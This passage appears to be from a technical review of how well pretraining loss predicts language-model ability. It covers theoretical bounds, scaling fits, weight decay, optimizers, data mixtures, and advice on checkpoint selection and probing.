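Very rare words cause another problem. Lowering the score of a word with probability $p$ by an amount $s$ raises the loss by at most $2sp$. Cutting a word's probability from $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-10}$ means lowering its score by 11.5, which raises the loss by at most 0.00023 nats but could reverse a linear classifier's decision. Wu and colleagues consider such sensitivity unnatural in a real task and use thresholds in their classifier to remove it.

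To deal with shifts, they propose that the hidden vectors contain a record of the shift. Set aside the few most probable words and call the rest the bulk. An anchor vector $v_0$ is a fixed vector whose product with the hidden vector $h$ approximates the logarithm of the bulk's summed exponentials, $Z_{\text{bulk}}$. Subtracting that product from a word's score gives

$$z_j - v_0 \cdot h \;\approx\; z_j - \ln Z_{\text{bulk}} = \ln\frac{p_j}{p_{\text{bulk}}}$$

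where $p_{\text{bulk}}$ is the combined probability of the bulk words. A common shift raises or lowers both terms on the left by the same amount, so it disappears. The corrected score depends only on the predicted probabilities, which the loss does constrain.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on about 70,000 tokens with finished GPT-2 and OPT models, two families of left-to-right models. An anchor vector usually approximated the logarithm well, though less so in GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M. They can't yet explain why it exists. If it does, and the task depends on a small set of words, their bound on the share of texts that a classifier gets wrong is

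$$\epsilon_{\text{CLS}} \le \frac{288\,\epsilon}{\mu\, p_b^2\, \Gamma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ has the same role as $\gamma$ above, $p_b$ is the lowest probability the bulk ever has, and $\Gamma$ is the margin by which the ideal classifier separates the two classes, adjusted for its number of words and largest weight.

*Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2023) proves that pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a task needs if the smallest singular value of the output weights is large. If that value is small, some direction in the hidden vectors barely affects the predictions, so the loss does little to shape it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have entirely dissimilar representations. Their representations are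 similar if their predictions are close under a stricter measure.

### The size of the gap early in training

Both bounds depend on $\epsilon$, which is large when a model has learned only token frequencies. At the estimated unigram loss of 7.27 nats, $\epsilon$ is at least about 5.9 nats, because the finished BERT reached a loss of 1.38.

With the most favourable values ($\tau = 0$, $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$), the bound from Saunshi and colleagues is then about 3.4. The hinge loss, a common measure of classification loss, is 1 for a classifier that gives every text a score of zero, so a bound of 3.4 doesn't guarantee any improvement over having no model. The bound improves on that classifier only if the gap is below 0.5 nats. If the relevant words have only a tenth of the total probability, the weights must be about 10 for a confident decision, and the gap must be below 0.005 nats.

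The other bound is no more informative at this stage. Its proof requires $\Gamma$ to be less than 6, so the bound is more than eight times the gap even when $\mu$ and $p_b$ are both 1. A gap of 5.9 nats gives a maximum error rate of about 4,700%. To guarantee an error rate below 50%, the gap would have to be below about 0.06 nats. The constant-vector model can have an anchor vector because its bulk sum never changes, so having one doesn't make hidden vectors useful unless the loss is also low.

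BERT's representations become useful long before these guarantees apply. In the ordinary BERT runs by Chen and colleagues, the loss fell by another 0.22 nats between steps 100,000 and 300,000, so the gap at step 100,000 was at least that large. With a gap that large, even the most favourable version of the bound from Wu and colleagues would allow an error rate above 100%. Yet BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 was already within a point of its value at step 300,000. A network with a large gap can have poor representations but doesn't have to, so these theorems are compatible with the lag but don't predict when it should end.

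## How well loss predicts ability in later training and larger models

Loss predicts a model's abilities much better after the early stage of pretraining. Developers use it to monitor a run, compare runs, and choose a checkpoint for fine-tuning. It works best for comparing runs that share their data and most of their settings. It is less reliable for choosing a checkpoint, because two models with the same loss can respond differently to further training.

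### Runs that fall on one curve

In 2024, Du and colleagues argued that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a certain level, and Gadre and colleagues used the loss to predict benchmark results. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, provide more recent evidence of this kind. They trained left-to-right models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Some runs used each document once, others repeated the documents many times, and others added paraphrases that a small language model had written. They fitted the loss with

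$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of fresh tokens and $D'$ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor $\eta$ is the value of one of these extra tokens compared with a fresh one, and the other constants come from the fit.

Runs with different model sizes and amounts of data can therefore end at the same loss. With the fitted constants, a 190-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion fresh tokens and a 600-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion both reach a loss of about 3.02. If loss determines ability, the two models should do about equally well on benchmarks.

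Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five reading and commonsense benchmarks against the loss on held-out text, and models of every size and data strategy fell on one curve. Some tests, such as the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, were too hard for models this small. For those, they measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, and the results again fell on a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts ability "independent of training setting".

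The range of settings was limited, since all the models shared an architecture, an optimizer and a source corpus, and the team chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss. The results are averages over several benchmarks, and the team did not fine-tune the models. Each of these restrictions matters in the cases where loss fails to predict ability.

There is some evidence that the advantage of better pretraining survives fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with 20 million to 680 million parameters that solve game puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining consistently did better after fine-tuning.

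### Equal losses, different models

At each update, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant $\lambda$, which most developers set to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in $\lambda$, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table compares the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the $\lambda$ that gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

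| Model | Training tokens per parameter | $\lambda$ with the lowest loss | $\lambda$ with the best fine-tuned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row has the clearest reversal. OLMo-2 reached a validation loss of 2.6088 with $\lambda$ at 0.1. The loss was worse with $\lambda$ at 0.3 (2.6208) and 1.0 (2.7064), but both of those models did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The increase at 0.3 is small, but the increase at 1.0 is almost 0.1 nats, which is large for models of the same size trained on the same text. It is equivalent to choosing among about 10% more equally likely candidates for each token.

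Loss was still useful for ruling out bad settings, since a $\lambda$ of 10 could raise it substantially. Overall, models with lower loss also tended to do better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues treat these correlations as only suggestive because no group had more than ten models, but the counterexamples don't depend on the correlations.

Linear probes revealed a difference between models that the loss did not. Han and colleagues trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Probes were generally more accurate at every layer in models with higher weight decay, and probe accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. The researchers argue that fine-tuning can build on features that are already easy to extract instead of creating them. This explanation is plausible, but higher weight decay also simplified the attention weights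 and reduced overfitting, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

The optimizer can make a similar difference. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how training combines the gradients from several small batches. Ordinary training measures all the gradients at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus takes a small step on a copy of the model after each batch, so it measures each new gradient at slightly different weights. It then passes the copy's total movement to the usual optimizer. On average, this favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients.

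To see why this could help, imagine that each source of training text has its own bowl-shaped loss. Two models can have the same average loss even if the bottoms of the bowls are close together in one and far apart in the other. If all the bowls have the same curvature $a$, the expected loss on a new task is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{new}}] = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where $K$ is the number of sources and $\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the bottoms are. At equal training loss, the model with the smaller spread should do better. The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources, which is hard to check for a maths benchmark.

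| Measure | 1 billion, AdamW | 1 billion, Nexus | 3 billion, AdamW | 3 billion, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.826 | 1.826 | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Average loss on the benchmarks | 1.786 | 1.758 | 1.633 | 1.601 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 21.9 | 23.6 | 37.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| GPQA accuracy (%) | 25.0 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 29.6 |

At three billion parameters, the pretraining losses were nearly equal, but GSM8K accuracy rose by 15 points with Nexus. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one, so the average is more convincing than individual results. Nexus raised average accuracy by 3.2 points while lowering the pretraining loss by only 0.004, whereas Muon, another optimizer, raised average accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered the loss by 0.029.

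Pretraining loss still mattered. When Chen and colleagues made the Nexus effect four times as strong, gradients from different batches agreed even more, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and average accuracy dropped to 37.7%. The average loss on the benchmarks reflected most of what the pretraining loss did not. In the larger model, it fell by 0.032, eight times as much as the pretraining loss. So part of the problem was measuring the loss on text that had too little in common with the tests.

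*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* suggests another reason why models of similar quality can perform differently after further training. It tested pretraining methods that favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. These methods consistently improved results after further training in models with 20 million to 150 million parameters. The loss at the end of pretraining measures a model only at its current weights, so it can't show how much ability the model would keep once fine-tuning changes them.

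### Long runs in chemistry and brain recording

Chemical language models provide a close comparison with BERT. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained encoders on molecules written as strings of symbols, masking tokens in the same way as BERT. They then tested the encoders with fine-tuning and linear probes on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's quantum properties.

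Researchers compared 17 checkpoints of an encoder with 4.87 million parameters, taken from four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. The held-out loss kept falling, but fine-tuned performance levelled off early and probe performance tended to get worse. On average, results peaked before the end of the first pass.

Sagawa and Kojima used a rank correlation to measure how well loss agreed with performance. It is 1 if the two measures rank the checkpoints in the same order from best to worst, and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For linear probes, the correlation was negative on 26 of the 36 tasks. Checkpoints with lower loss tended to have worse probe results, so loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. But when they compared seven encoders of different sizes, lower loss usually went with better results.

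The encoder kept getting better at filling in gaps in the test molecules while its vectors became less useful for predicting their properties. It had not simply memorised its training molecules, because the loss also fell on molecules it had never trained on. The test molecules were not too unfamiliar either, because the masked-token loss fell on those as well.

The amount of training may matter more. By the end of the first pass, this small encoder had trained on about 8,700 tokens per parameter, over 60 times as many as the most heavily trained OLMo-2 model in the weight-decay study. The late decline is therefore weak evidence about large language models, which usually train on far fewer tokens per parameter. It is also no evidence about the early lag in BERT, because the first trained checkpoint comes at about step 5,900, after the learning rate has finished warming up.

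Models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, show a similar decline. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trains encoders to predict codes for hidden stretches of a recording and tests them on 23 tasks, including recognising emotions and stages of sleep. In two of its runs, scores fell as the loss fell.

| Encoder | Passes through the data | Pretraining loss | Test | Average score |
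|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 million parameters, 79,910 hours of recordings | 9 to 49 | 8.322 to 7.949 | Linear probe | 52.98% to 51.71% |
| 46.3 million parameters, 49,628 hours | 29 to 49 | 6.214 to 6.079 | Fine-tuning | 59.05% to 57.07% |

The drop in the second row is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the earlier checkpoint for its high fine-tuned score. But a third encoder's score dropped about two points while its loss fell, and it got worse on 16 of the 23 tasks, so one odd test can't explain the decline.

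Overfitting is a more likely explanation here than in chemistry because the encoders went through the same recordings up to 50 times, and the table gives training loss. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that training and held-out loss diverged in robot-control models, which learn by removing noise from examples of movements. Later checkpoints had a lower training loss at every noise level, but a higher held-out loss when there was little noise to remove. Averaging the held-out loss over all noise levels could have hidden this increase.

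### A change of training data

Many developers now finish pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) shows how this can change the relation between loss and ability. It describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that predicts both the next token and a summary of the next four-token group. In the first stage, the model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens of broad text, and its benchmark scores rose steadily as its loss fell. The model finished with a loss 0.091 below that of OLMo-3-7B, a smaller model trained on the same data, and averaged 49.0 on the benchmarks against 46.6.

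The relation reversed in the second stage, which used a new training mixture. Among the three configurations the team tried, the lower the final training loss, the worse the benchmark results. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* suggests that the new mixture no longer matched the benchmarks. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison alone doesn't test it.

A lower average loss can conceal a higher loss on part of the data:

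$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on one kind of text and $w_k$ is its share of the tokens. Suppose code makes up 10% of the mixture. If the loss on code rises by 0.2 nats and the loss on everything else falls by 0.05, the average still falls by 0.025. The actual second-stage mixture was about 10% code. The finished model beat OLMo-3-7B on average and its training loss was 0.027 lower, but it did slightly worse on code.

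Measuring the loss separately for each task helps, but even that loss doesn't always predict accuracy. The table compares the two finished models on three tests. The loss is in bits per byte, which is the total loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better.

| Test after the second stage | Loss, OLMo-3-7B | Loss, NCP-ArchPreview | Accuracy, OLMo-3-7B | Accuracy, NCP-ArchPreview |
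|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.356 | 0.381 | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.362 | 0.339 | 49.3% | 45.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.443 | 0.454 | 49.0% | 50.9% |

On all three tests, the model with the lower loss was less accurate. A likely reason is that the loss measures the probability of one particular written solution, but a model can solve a maths or programming problem in many other ways. Qin and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their hardest benchmarks, and it worked across a wide range of model sizes, where the differences in loss were much larger than here.

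Loss can also mislead developers when they choose a mixture of training data. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) trained models on data that was always 70% ordinary Python code and varied the rest. The loss on an added source could fall without that source helping the model write code. A method that trained more on the sources whose loss seemed likely to fall furthest scored 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than fixed mixtures on the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts.

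*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a different conflict, which arose in choosing among three mixtures of training data. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture rich in instruction-style examples had the best average score at every checkpoint tested, and one rich in web text had the worst. To predict how larger models would score, the team extrapolated the loss on ten held-out datasets, along with each model's loss on the answers it generated for the benchmark questions. They then converted these losses into benchmark scores, using a relation fitted to earlier models. The predicted order was the opposite, with web text first and instruction-style examples last.

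That reversal is a forecast, so it doesn't prove that the losses were the better guide. But small-model scores are not necessarily more reliable than losses, because instruction-style examples may teach a small model the test format early on, and that advantage could fade with scale.

### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

In most single runs, the last checkpoint has the lowest loss or close to it, so choosing by loss usually means choosing the last one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that an earlier checkpoint generalised better in one long language-model run. After the same further training on maths, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, while the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also generalised better than those from the end of pretraining and from the extra stage that followed it. The additional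 training had improved results on material similar to the training data, but not on the wider tests.

A typical pair of checkpoints would probably differ less, because the researchers chose one that did consistently well on a set of small tests and one that did consistently badly. The small tests do seem useful, since the checkpoint that did better on them before any fine-tuning was also the better starting point.

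The measured benefit of further pretraining also depends on how the model is tested after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on a set of conversations. The later the checkpoint, the lower the loss on held-out conversations from the same set, but the loss on conversations from another source levelled off or rose slightly. In direct comparisons, answers from models fine-tuned from late checkpoints were about as good as answers from the model fine-tuned from the final checkpoint.

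Even models with similar benchmark scores after fine-tuning can respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, no more than 1% of what had come before. After identical fine-tuning, the six were within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. The researchers then trained them further, either on pairs of better and worse answers or by rewarding correct ones. The same procedure produced very different results across the six models.

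Loss sometimes predicts later performance better than a test score does. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studied models that were fine-tuned on worked examples and then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Repeating the examples more often kept improving the score after fine-tuning but reduced the gains from reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out examples rose with this repetition, and it predicted the final result better than the fine-tuned score did. Unlike a pretraining loss, this loss had the advantage of being measured after fine-tuning and on the kind of data that the next stage would use.

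Noise makes small differences between checkpoints hard to trust. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from learning an artificial language of nested brackets before ordinary text. It compared models with and without this step in 12 combinations of model size and data. In five or six of them, the effect on BLiMP changed sign depending on whether the researchers used one checkpoint or averaged over several. On a broader set of tests, none of the 12 effects changed sign.

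Such noise could make a smooth relation between loss and grammatical ability appear to reverse. It is a less convincing explanation for the BERT experiments, where suppressing syntactic attention lowered BLiMP accuracy by 12 points but barely changed the loss.

### Why the findings differ

The favourable results and the failures mostly come from different comparisons.

| Part of the comparison | Loss is usually a good guide when | Loss is more likely to mislead when |
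|---|---|---|
| Training data | The runs draw on the same source text | The mixture changes, or training repeats the data many times |
| Training method | The optimizer is the same and its settings suit each run | The optimizer or weight decay differs |
| Size of the difference | Losses span a wide range | Losses differ by a few hundredths of a nat |
| Result of interest | An average over many tasks | One task or skill |
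| Use of the model | Direct testing | Frozen vectors or further training |

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the compared models range in loss. Models with 14 million and 600 million parameters differ so much in both loss and ability that small exceptions hardly affect the curve. Two versions of a three-billion-parameter model can differ by only 0.004 in loss, and with so small a difference, the choice of optimizer may matter more than the loss. A single curve can therefore fit the first group even though the second shows a 15-point gap in GSM8K accuracy. The theoretical guarantees don't rule out such gaps either, since they apply only very close to the minimum loss.

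Repeated data is a less certain part of the explanation. Qin and colleagues also repeated their training text, but those runs stayed on the common curve. They used validation loss and adjusted weight decay, so the risk may come more from repeating data without checking for overfitting than from repetition itself. The chemical encoders do not fit this account well, because their held-out loss did not show a problem either.

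### Practical rules for reading a loss curve

A comparison between two losses is meaningful only if both models face the same prediction problem. They need the same held-out text, the same amount of context and, if the loss is per token, the same tokenizer. For left-to-right models with different tokenizers, bits per byte is a better measure:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{n_{\text{bytes}}\,\ln 2}$$

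The numerator is the total loss in nats on the text, and $n_{\text{bytes}}$ is the text's length in bytes. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.8 nats per token and its tokens average four bytes, while model B has a loss of 3.3 and its tokens average five. Model B has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per byte, at 0.95 bits compared with 1.01 for model A.

Bits per byte does not make losses comparable for models like BERT, because their masked-token losses do not add up to the probability of a text. Comparing these models' losses requires the same tokenizer and masking rate, since hiding more of a sentence leaves less context for each prediction. The share of selected tokens that stay visible also has to match, because a model can partly copy those. The safest method is to save one set of masked passages and use it for every checkpoint. The EEG encoders are an extreme example because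 each collection of recordings had its own separately trained set of codes to predict, so a loss of 6.1 on one and 7.9 on another doesn't show which encoder is better.

It is also worth splitting up the total loss, which for BERT means plotting at least the masked-token and next-sentence losses separately. A developer who cares about code, medical text and Finnish should keep held-out samples of each and plot a separate loss curve for each one. Developers should also plot held-out loss alongside training loss, especially when the training data repeats.

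Probes are most useful in four situations:

- Early in training, when the loss can fall a long way without much improvement in linguistic probes.
- After a change of optimizer, weight decay or data mixture, which can alter the vectors without much change in the loss.
- Late in a long run, particularly for a small encoder.
- Whenever the finished system will use the model's vectors without fine-tuning it.

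Probing is a poor substitute for fine-tuning when the model will be fine-tuned. In *LaBraM at Scale*, the two methods ranked 80 of 325 pairs of encoders differently. They agreed much more closely in the weight-decay experiments. Because agreement varies, it is sensible to test a few checkpoints with both methods before relying on probes alone.

Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints regularly on a small sample from the intended task. They also tried two measures that don't require this testing during pretraining, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of its gradients, but neither was reliable. A practical version of their advice is to run a few tests that take little compute at every saved checkpoint, fine-tune briefly from three or four of the best checkpoints, and choose among those. If reinforcement learning will follow, the trial should also include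 a short run of it.

The sample used to choose a model has to be separate from the final test, or the chosen model will look better than it is. Small differences in score also need more than one measurement. An accuracy of 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone, and variation between checkpoints adds to it. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces that variation, and repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows how much variation remains.
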